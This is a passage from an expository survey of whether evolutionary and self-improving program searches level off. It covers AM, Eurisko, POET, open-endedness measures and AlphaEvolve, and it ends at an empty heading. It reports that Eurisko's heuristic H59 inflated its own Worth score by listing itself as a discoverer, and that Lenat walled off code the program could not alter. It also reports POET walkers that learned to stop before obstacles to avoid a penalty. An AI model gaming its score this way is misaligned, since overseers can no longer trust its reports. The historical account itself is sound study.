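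A search that never slows down can still seem to level off by chance. Suppose it makes large jumps at random moments, on average once every 100,000 generations. In about 23% of runs lasting 200,000 generations, at least one jump will come in the first half and none in the second, so the search will seem to have levelled off. In another 23%, the order will be reversed and the search will seem to speed up.

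This kind of luck can explain a misleading curve in one run, but it can't easily explain why the hyperbola fitted better than the power law in all ten. If the search had not slowed down, some of the curves should have bent upwards, and of the two, only the power law can fit an upward bend. So the search in Avida probably did slow down, even though some of the ceilings were not real.

Large jumps also hide small improvements. Four continued runs in the extreme case look flat on a graph that spans dozens of doublings. One had declined by less than 2%, while another had gained more than 35%, about half of what the bacteria gained in 50,000 generations. A 35% gain is less than half a doubling, so it barely shows on the graph.

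The bacterial curve is easier to extrapolate because it averages many small gains across several populations, so no single mutation matters much. It also leaves out the experiment's most striking jump, in which one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that neither the ancestor nor the other populations can use. This changed the competition so much that the standard fitness test no longer worked, and the researchers excluded the population from then on. The power law therefore describes how the other populations became better at competing for glucose, but does not estimate how often bacteria might evolve the ability to use a new food.

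## Eurisko: a program that revised its own search rules

In most of the computer searches described so far, the rules for changing candidates stay the same throughout a run, or the search adjusts a single setting such as the step size. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build a program, Eurisko, that would improve the rules themselves. He conceived it in 1976, after an earlier program, AM, had produced mathematical concepts quickly for a while and then slowed down.

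### How AM reached prime numbers

AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, according to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try next or helps to judge a result. AM kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the most promising. It could use the heuristics that applied to a task to define new concepts, look for examples of them and add tasks to the list.

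Each concept in AM had a definition in the programming language Lisp, usually a few lines of code that tested whether something was an example of it. Lenat's *EURISKO* gives the example of a "set of sets", whose test checks that the input is a set and that every element is also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it had a test for lists of lists. It treated the result as a new concept and could then search for examples and patterns.

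Another heuristic took any operation on two inputs and gave it the same input twice. This turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces how AM got from sets to prime numbers. One heuristic, CANONIZE, looked for a way to make all lists of the same length identical, and found that replacing every element with the symbol T achieved this. The resulting strings of Ts behave like whole numbers, with TTT as 3, although Lenat, not AM, named them "Numbers". AM then defined arithmetic operations on them. When it found that some numbers had exactly two factors, it made these a separate concept, the primes. After restricting addition to primes, it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

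Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that AM defined two hundred new concepts in one hour-long run, and that about half were reasonable. But the further AM moved from set theory, the less its heuristics helped. They no longer steered it away from useless ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat at first concluded that AM did worse because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it reached. The obvious remedy was to apply heuristics to the heuristics themselves.

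### Rules as objects to alter and score

Eurisko stored each heuristic, like any other concept, as a list of labelled entries called slots. Some slots held the conditions under which the heuristic applied, and others the actions to take. One slot held a score from 0 to 1,000 called Worth, and others recorded how often the heuristic had succeeded and how long it took. One chip-design heuristic had a Worth of 750, with 12 successes and one failure.

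Because heuristics were concepts, a heuristic could even be applied to itself. Lenat and his co-authors give this example:

- **Original rule:** if something is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time, look for more specialised versions of it.
- **One of the rules it produced from itself:** if something is sometimes useful but usually just takes up a lot of time, look for extremely specialised versions of it.

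Eurisko also derived rules from its failures. It once generalised a successful heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never useful in any additional case. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

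Heuristics could manipulate their own scores. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could have changed any safeguard in the ordinary code, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not modify it. Modern coding agents that edit their own code pose the same problem.

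Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled its search, but he reports that this always led to bugs. Eurisko improved some of its search rules, but other parts of the program stayed as Lenat had written them.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a fleet of twenty large ships he thought looked reasonable. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules and used them to guide later changes.

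At first the changes were random. After many battles, the rules favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Eurisko also arrived at a general rule that the best value for almost any setting was near, but not at, an extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of these ships and 5 of the enemy's 20. But that left 81 ships against 15, and four exchanges later the enemy had no ships left.

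The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko designed a very different fleet, mostly fast and unarmoured, which won in 1982. Lenat credits general heuristics that still held, such as the one about nearly extreme values. Before a regional tournament with a dozen last-minute rule changes, Eurisko designed another winner in two days. This is the best evidence that its earlier search made later search faster, though nobody measured how long Eurisko would have taken without the learned rules.

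Lenat credits himself with about 60% of the 1981 victory and Eurisko with 40%, and says neither could have won alone. The program ran for 1,300 hours in all. After each night's run, he deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He also recognised the importance of some results Eurisko undervalued. In one simulated battle, a tiny lifeboat was its fleet's only survivor because no enemy weapon could hit it, and Lenat made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship. His opponent in the 1981 final surrendered without a shot after Lenat explained what the ship could do.

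Lenat's daily selection was therefore part of the search. The victories show that a person and a program could improve a fleet together, but not how far the program would have got alone.

The game also suited Eurisko because few people had searched its rules for loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Early gains in such a domain are weak evidence of how much a program will improve once the loopholes run out.

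### Chips, animals and mathematics

Lenat and colleagues also used Eurisko to design three-dimensional computer chips. In the first experiment it quickly produced well-known devices such as the transistor, but they had chosen the basic components and operations with those devices in mind. A systematic search of more abstract designs then yielded little, apart from a compact memory circuit. When they added heuristics to guide the search, one that favoured symmetry almost immediately produced a new device that computed two logical functions at once. Gibbons, the team's chip expert, fabricated it in April 1982.

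The device is better evidence than a score inside the program because it worked in a laboratory. But even with guidance, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the chip work used roughly ten times as much computing as the fleet designs. Eurisko also introduced a bug while modifying itself. As a result, it treated one supposed memory circuit as if it included a column of parts that Eurisko had never specified.

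Lenat reports a more direct comparison from a simulation of evolving animals. The animals hardly improved with random mutation, but they improved quickly when Eurisko used heuristics about which traits should change together. One animal acquired thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. As on the NK landscapes, knowing which variables interact makes useful changes easier to find. Lenat gives no improvement curves, so the comparison doesn't show whether the faster progress later slowed.

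Eurisko was built to find the heuristics AM lacked, and mathematics, where AM's progress had slowed, was the closest test of whether it could. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that Eurisko represented them too rigidly.

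### Why small changes stopped working

Lenat later explained AM's early success differently. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* made the new explanation well known. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts have short definitions in it, and a small change to one of them often gives another useful concept. AM was really searching among short Lisp programs. As it built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes were much less likely to produce anything meaningful.

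The number of possible expressions grows quickly with their length. Suppose a language has 100 terms. There are then a million possible expressions of three terms and 10^20 of ten. But if the search has already named a combination of eight terms that the ten-term expression contains, that expression needs only three terms, and there are again about a million candidates. A search can therefore offset the growth of its definitions by naming useful combinations, provided it can identify which ones are worth naming.

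Eurisko started slowly for the same reason. Lenat's first attempts to apply heuristics to heuristics gave terrible results, because each heuristic was two large blocks of code, one for conditions and one for actions. Some blocks were over a page long, and almost any change broke them. Over several years, Lenat and the program divided the blocks among many specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes began to produce useful heuristics again.

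One would expect this if the notation was the problem, but Lenat changed much else in those years, so it wasn't a controlled experiment. He also admits some circularity in explaining the programs' successes and failures by criteria he derived from them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had carried out the follow-up studies needed to establish why it succeeded and failed.

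Kenneth Haase of MIT came closest to such a study by building his own version of Eurisko, called Cyrano. An early prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Haase calls Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one small change away from AM's starting definitions, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five changes away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase thought AM's real achievement was defining intermediate concepts, such as number, that made later ones easier to reach and showed why they were interesting.

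AM could continue only if its heuristics also worked on the concepts they had produced, which Haase calls closing the cycle of discovery. The heuristic that defined primes met this condition because it took two classes of objects and produced a third, which it could combine with others in the same way. CANONIZE could detect only a few simple differences between lists, such as the order or number of their elements, so it did not work on the numbers it had helped to create. AM used it successfully only once, for its most important step.

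Haase redesigned Cyrano so that its new concepts would always be usable as inputs for further discovery. By 1987, the redesigned program had not progressed far enough to show whether this would prevent the slowdown. So Haase identified a requirement for a lasting search, but didn't show that meeting it would be enough.

### The recovered code

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private, and for about forty years other researchers had to rely largely on his descriptions. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code of both programs in 2023 by searching an online archive of old Stanford files for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death that year. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko, almost unchanged, on a revived version of its original Lisp system.

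So a working program did exist, and anyone can now inspect how its heuristics operate. It is still unclear how much it achieved without Lenat. The files come from his Stanford account, but the long Traveller runs took place on Xerox computers, so some of the heuristics that Eurisko learned there may be missing. A good test would repeat the fleet design without anyone deleting or rewarding heuristics, but no such test seems to have been published.

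### Hall's case for unlimited learning

Critics of self-improving AI had long used Eurisko as evidence by the time Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on it in the debate over fast takeoff. Hall says that people who speak of the "bootstrap fallacy" mention AM and Eurisko more often than any other later programs, ironically because these came closest to learning the way their designers wanted. He adds that genetic programming has "exactly the same search-limited ceiling on complexity".

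Hall offers no measurements to support this comparison, which is only partly right. In both cases, the search becomes harder as the programs it builds grow. But in Langdon's long runs, most changes to large programs had no effect, while in AM, changes increasingly produced meaningless concepts. Langdon's results, which came after Hall's paper, are also clearer evidence of a slowdown than of a ceiling.

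Hall accepts that many learning machines have stopped improving, but denies that we can generalise from them to all possible ones. He asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. If such a threshold exists, failures below it are not evidence about what happens above it. This reasoning is logically sound, but Hall still has to show that the threshold exists.

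One of Hall's arguments does rest on a theorem. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry out this method exactly, and Hall calls the result only suggestive, but he sees no barrier to ever better approximations. But the theorem doesn't limit how much computation each improvement would take, so it doesn't rule out a search that becomes hopelessly slow.

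Hall's argument from biological reproduction is openly an analogy. No factory can copy itself, but cells can, so perhaps a mind could build a larger mind. He goes further with evolution, reasoning that it should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM stalled in number theory, unless something kept the search manageable as organisms became more complex. That inference is plausible, but he doesn't identify the mechanism. Programmers might be able to copy it if it lies in how genes encode organisms, but a better search program alone would not be enough if evolution continued because new environments and competitors kept creating easy improvements.

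Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing case. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and can get stuck in mistaken ways of thinking, but a community can preserve what its members learn and let others try different approaches. Hall sees no upper limit to what science can learn this way, and argues that if we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of such machines.

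The argument from one such machine to a community of them has some merit, but it assumes machines as capable as research scientists. The claim that science has no limit is an extrapolation from a few centuries of progress, and progress that will eventually level off can look unlimited for a long time. Machine scientists would also need real experiments, which take time, to go beyond the physics built into their simulators. Lenat notes that a discovery program with a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not arrive at Einstein's, because the simulator contains nothing beyond Newton.

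Even if Hall is right, unlimited learning could keep slowing down, as a power law does. Hall expects a slower takeoff than some writers feared, because early human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their improvements could build on one another without limit.

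## POET: a system that keeps inventing new problems

Most of the searches described so far had a fixed goal or a fixed environment. If evolution has kept going because new environments created new things to improve, a program might keep going by inventing its own problems. Researchers at Uber AI Labs built such a program, POET, in 2019. POET drew on earlier experiments in which a fixed goal held a search back long before the search reached it.

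### A maze where following the goal fails

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious fitness function rewards a robot for stopping close to the goal. But the maze had dead ends near the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scored better than one that had completed the first part of the correct route.

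Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for stopping where few others have stopped. A robot's score is the average squared distance from its end point to the nearest few end points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of robots that were unusual in their time. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there scores low, so the search spreads elsewhere.

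| Basis for selection | Easier maze: runs solved, out of 40 | Harder maze: runs solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random choice | 21 | 4 |

On the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. On the easier one it worked, but took about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

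Novelty search still depended on some knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they stopped, which suited the task of reaching a particular point. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs. The outer walls also helped by limiting where a robot could stop. With two of them removed, robots could count as novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

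### How POET works

Even novelty search eventually runs out of new behaviours if the maze never changes. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), therefore lets the problems evolve too. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own walker, a simulated two-legged robot controlled by a small neural network. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps.

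1. **Training.** POET tries 512 random variations of each walker's network on that walker's course and shifts the network towards those that scored well. Walkers earn points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. To solve a course, a walker must reach the end with a score of at least 230.
2. **New courses.** At intervals, POET copies courses whose walkers score 200 or more and alters the copies slightly, for example by widening the gaps.
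3. **Filtering.** A copy of the old course's walker tries the new course. POET rejects the course as too hard if the score is below 50, and as too easy if it is above 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. When the list of active courses is full, it retires the oldest.
4. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

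Transfer can free a walker from a local optimum. One walker learned to cross flat ground on its knees, and 3,000 more iterations of training did not make it stand up. A copy of it on a course with small stumps had to learn to stand to jump over them. POET then transferred this copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in the hardest of their three categories.

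### Direct training on the same courses

Wang and colleagues also took five difficult courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, making five attempts per course with the same training method. The best score on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling.

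A stronger alternative was to start on flat ground and add obstacles step by step until the course matched the target. This often worked for the easiest category but failed for the two harder ones. Each attempt received as many training steps as POET had spent on the chain of courses leading to its solution.

That budget left out POET's training on other courses, so a whole POET run used much more computation. The comparison also included only courses that POET had solved, and POET can't be directed towards a course that somebody specifies in advance. The experiment is good evidence that training on other courses can lead to solutions that direct training misses, but it doesn't show that POET needs less computation to solve a given problem.

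POET also needed more iterations as its problems got harder. The average time from creating a course to solving it was 638 iterations in the easiest category, 1,180 in the middle one and 2,178 in the hardest.

### Enhanced POET

The original program could vary only a few types of obstacle, each up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this fixed list with a second neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Because the network can grow as it evolves, it can in theory produce any landscape.

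POET now needed another way to tell whether a course was new, since a list of gap widths and stump heights no longer described it. The enhanced version tests all current and archived walkers on each course and ranks them. A course is novel if the resulting ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

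Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter. To replace an environment's current agent, an agent from another environment now had to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores. The chance of replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the original transfers had succeeded by luck.

To measure continued progress, they counted the novel courses that POET both created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, so POET could not raise the count by returning to old challenges. They ran each version five times. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as it ran out of new courses. The enhanced version's count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000.

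Wang and colleagues say this slowdown occurs because harder courses take longer to learn, not because new ones run short. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because the walker's body can only cross so much. They call the algorithm "arguably unbounded" and attribute the limit to the obstacle courses. Changing the terrain removed the earlier plateau, which supports part of this view. But testing whether the algorithm has limits of its own would require a much richer world.

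### A target that keeps moving

*A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* (Turney, 2000) describes a simpler system whose fitness appears to rise without limit. As in OneMax, candidates are strings of bits, and fitness is the number of bits that match a target. But after every 100 births, each bit of the target has a 20% chance of flipping. Mutation can also lengthen or shorten a string, and the target grows so that it is always at least as long as the longest candidate. Ten extra bits in each string set its mutation rate.

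In ten runs of ten million births, fitness and string length kept rising, while the mutation rate settled between 3% and 5%. When Turney kept the target fixed, mutation died out in all ten runs, after 165,300 births on average. Most mutations damage a string that already matches a fixed target well, so selection favours strings that mutate less. A moving target keeps mutation useful, but when the target changed every 100 births, about 10% of it had to change each time to prevent mutation from dying out.

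Fitness in this model can't exceed the length of the string, so it can rise forever only if strings keep growing. They stop growing when mutation stops. Growth and continued mutation are not enough in every system. Langdon's programs could also grow, but most changes to them stopped having any effect.

In Turney's model, strings even gain more fitness in each period between target changes than in the one before. This is close to what Mottram asked for, an optimiser that doesn't slow down. But the model makes improvement unusually easy, because every new bit is worth one point and interacts with no others. Part of the acceleration is probably strings regaining lost fitness, since a longer string loses more matches whenever the target changes. Turney conjectures that fitness would rise forever but doesn't prove it.

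### Measuring open-endedness

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues developed activity statistics to test whether an evolving system keeps producing useful novelties. Each component, such as a gene or a genotype, has a counter that goes up for as long as the component survives. The researchers compare these counts with those from a copy of the system in which selection is random. If components last much longer in the original system, selection is probably preserving them. The system passes the test for unbounded evolution if such components keep appearing and either their variety or their average count keeps growing.

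Lehman and Stanley point out that Geb, a simulated world of competing agents, passes this test but doesn't seem to approach the diversity or complexity of nature. So the test can detect continued adaptation without showing that anything very complex has evolved.

The MODES measures, which Dolson, Wiser and colleagues published in 2019, separate several properties that a single score could combine. The calculation first excludes lineages that soon die out and parts of the genome that don't affect fitness. It then measures change since the last check, novelty compared with the population's whole history, the complexity of the most complex organism, and the variety of coexisting organisms. A population that alternates forever between two forms would keep scoring on change but not on novelty.

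Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that also covers systems without genes. An observer watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let E(t, T) be the expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

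- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E(t′, T) < E(t, T).

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the probabilities, later images are no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the second condition because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't understand them or an expert who already knows them all.

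This definition doesn't rule out a slowdown. Suppose the expected error is 2 − 1/2^(T−t), which gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 for products one, two and three steps ahead. Later products are always harder to predict, and seeing more of the sequence always helps, so the system meets both conditions. But the error never reaches 2, and the increases soon become too small to notice.

Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems that are open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only for a time. Their example of the second kind is AdA, an agent that trained on tasks from a simulated world with 25 billion variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month because the range of tasks and the size of its neural network were both limited.

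### Tasks written by language models

More recent systems use language models to create a wider range of problems than POET does. OMNI-EPIC, presented by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to write the code for new tasks and their scoring rules. It also uses a model to judge whether each task is interestingly different from earlier ones. These tasks can vary far more than POET's terrain, but they still have to run in a physics simulator.

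*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, applies a filter like POET's to reasoning problems. One language model both invents small programming puzzles and solves them, and its answers are checked by running the code. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder puzzles. After this training, it also did better on standard coding and mathematics tests written by people.

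### Endless novelty and endless improvement

A system could produce new things forever without getting better at anything in particular. In the maze without outer walls, for example, a robot could always find another empty spot to stop in. Wang and colleagues consider the similar objection that POET might be wandering almost at random through possible problems. They reply that its walkers learned to cross very rough ground, walk efficiently and brace for landings, and that the other methods tested could not match POET on the harder courses.

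This is a good answer to the objection about randomness, but it doesn't show that later walkers are better overall. POET's walkers tend to specialise in particular courses, so the number of solved courses can keep rising as the program adds specialists, even if none of them crosses the earlier courses better than the old walkers did. The growing collection would be useful to someone who needs a different walker for each type of ground, but might offer little to someone who needs one walker for all of them.

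A better test of general improvement would compare walkers from different stages of a run on the same courses, none of which they had trained on. AdA passed this kind of test, because a single agent learned to handle a growing range of tasks outside its training set. Its progress therefore included improvement as well as novelty, though the novelty began to level off.

Competition can also tie novelty to improvement. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones. But AlphaGo improved only at Go.

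*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another. Each new program had to beat its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the programs got better against human-written opponents they had not faced, even as programs from separate runs behaved more and more alike.

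## AlphaEvolve: a language model in place of random mutation

Langdon's runs and AM both slowed down partly because fewer and fewer changes to their programs did anything useful. A language model has learned from large amounts of human-written code, so it can suggest changes that a programmer might try, such as adding random restarts to a search that keeps getting stuck. Many of these suggestions fail, but a much larger share are worth testing than with random mutation.

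A made-up example shows what this could do to an improvement curve. Suppose one in a million random edits improves a program, while one in a hundred edits suggested by a language model does. Suppose also that, with either method, each improvement halves the chance of the next, as the average step does on a fully random NK landscape. For the same number of evaluations, the language model finds about 13 more improvements than random mutation does. But the average wait between improvements still doubles each time. To change the shape of the curve, the language model would have to keep useful edits from becoming rarer.

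The current line of such systems began in 2023 with Google DeepMind's FunSearch, and AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of suggestions from much stronger models.

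### The loop, step by step

The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent and a few other programs from a database of earlier attempts. The database balances high scores against variety, partly by keeping several separate populations.
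2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided, such as a research paper.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which quotes the exact lines to remove and gives their replacements. In the original system, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Easy tests can come first, so that faulty programs drop out before they use much computing time.
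5. The new program and its scores enter the database, and promising programs reappear in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions in its prompts, a small step towards systems that edit their own search procedure.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

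This division of labour avoids a known weakness of language models. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that they stagnated when they had to choose the numbers themselves, even on the quadratic bowl, which a simple evolution strategy solves easily.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. It also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Researchers already knew of methods that need fewer than 49, but those either work only in special number systems or don't extend to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found its method by starting from a standard program that looks for such methods and improving that program through 15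 mutations. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres that would otherwise sit idle. Google measured this gain after introducing the rule, not only in a simulator. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, by 23% on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Optimising that code took days, where it had previously taken engineers months.

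On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in roughly 5%. A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao then tried it on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and did not match it in others. The team included even problems they had attempted only briefly, so the list is not limited to successes.

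Some of the results depended on human help. On one number-theory problem, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. On another, it did much better once they told it that a better solution was possible, without saying how to find it. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem. They consider it good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

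### Comparisons with repeated sampling

To measure what the evolutionary loop contributes, Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve without it, giving the language models the same initial program every time. The results were significantly worse on both tasks they tested, the matrix problem and the kissing number, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. On the matrix problem, the results were also worse when a single small language model replaced the usual mixture. Both tasks are among AlphaEvolve's best-known successes, so these findings may not hold for other tasks.

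In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods, giving each method the same budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling uses a language model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and then generates another batch. It builds on earlier programs but doesn't favour those with higher scores.

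| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
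| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Across the nine problems, repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and tied with it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied with it on two. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences, but there is little sign that its complex method for choosing parents was worthwhile.

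Sequential sampling, which also builds on earlier programs, did better than independent sampling overall, so these results don't show that building on earlier programs is useless. They also provide little evidence about long runs. AlphaEvolve's figures probably reflect a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives some reason to think that design matters too. It presents another open-source system, which outperformed both ShinkaEvolve and a similar program called OpenEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets.

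The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

### A jackpot, then a flat line

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 iterations, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They call the usual pattern of improvement "jackpot-then-flat". Most of the effort went into programs that contributed nothing to the winning program, which was typically four to six edits away from the initial one.

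The median run reached its best score about 75% of the way through on mathematical problems and 49% of the way through on programming-contest problems. If a search drew 100 programs at random and learned nothing from them, the best would be equally likely to appear at any point, so the median would be about halfway. The later timing on the mathematical problems suggests that those searches were building on what they had found, while the timing on the contest problems is close to what random drawing would produce.

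*PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar systems in longer runs, where the task was to recover the equation of a simulated oscillator from data. Searches that hadn't found a good equation early were unlikely to find one later. In ten runs of 1,000 iterations with OpenEvolve, the best run's final error was about 1,200 times smaller than the worst run's.

Yan and colleagues attribute much of this to prompts filled with failed attempts. Successful edits are rare, so a record of past experiments soon consists mostly of failures. The language model tends to propose ideas like those in its prompt, which adds more failures to the record.

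*Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes the problem with Bayes' rule. Let A be the algorithm the search needs, and let "history" stand for the earlier programs and feedback in the prompt. Then

P(A | task, history) / P(A | task) = P(history | task, A) / P(history | task).

The left side compares the chance that the model writes A with and without the history. Suppose the model writes A in 1% of replies when given only the task, and the history is a quarter as likely to accompany A as to accompany replies in general. Adding the history then lowers the chance of A to 0.25%. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse than asking the model directly for a solution, and did not improve as they ran.

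Searches also stagnate when they **lose diversity**. Mutation is meant to supply variety, but a language model's mutations can reduce it. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studied chains in which a model repeatedly changed a program. Most chains largely stopped producing new programs within 50 to 100 steps, and many alternated between the same two. The programs' structure varied even less than their wording, and some chains visited only one or two structures in 300 steps.

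Pelleriti and colleagues found a related kind of repetition. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted from the same lineage, typically about five iterations earlier. This share grew in 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate, and restoring a line can be sensible once the code around it has changed. Still, the repetition suggests that the searches spent effort on ideas they had already discarded.

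Running several populations in parallel should help preserve variety. But according to Yan and colleagues, existing systems usually exchange programs on a fixed schedule, replacing the weakest populations with copies of the strongest whether or not this is useful at the time.

### Attempts to restart progress

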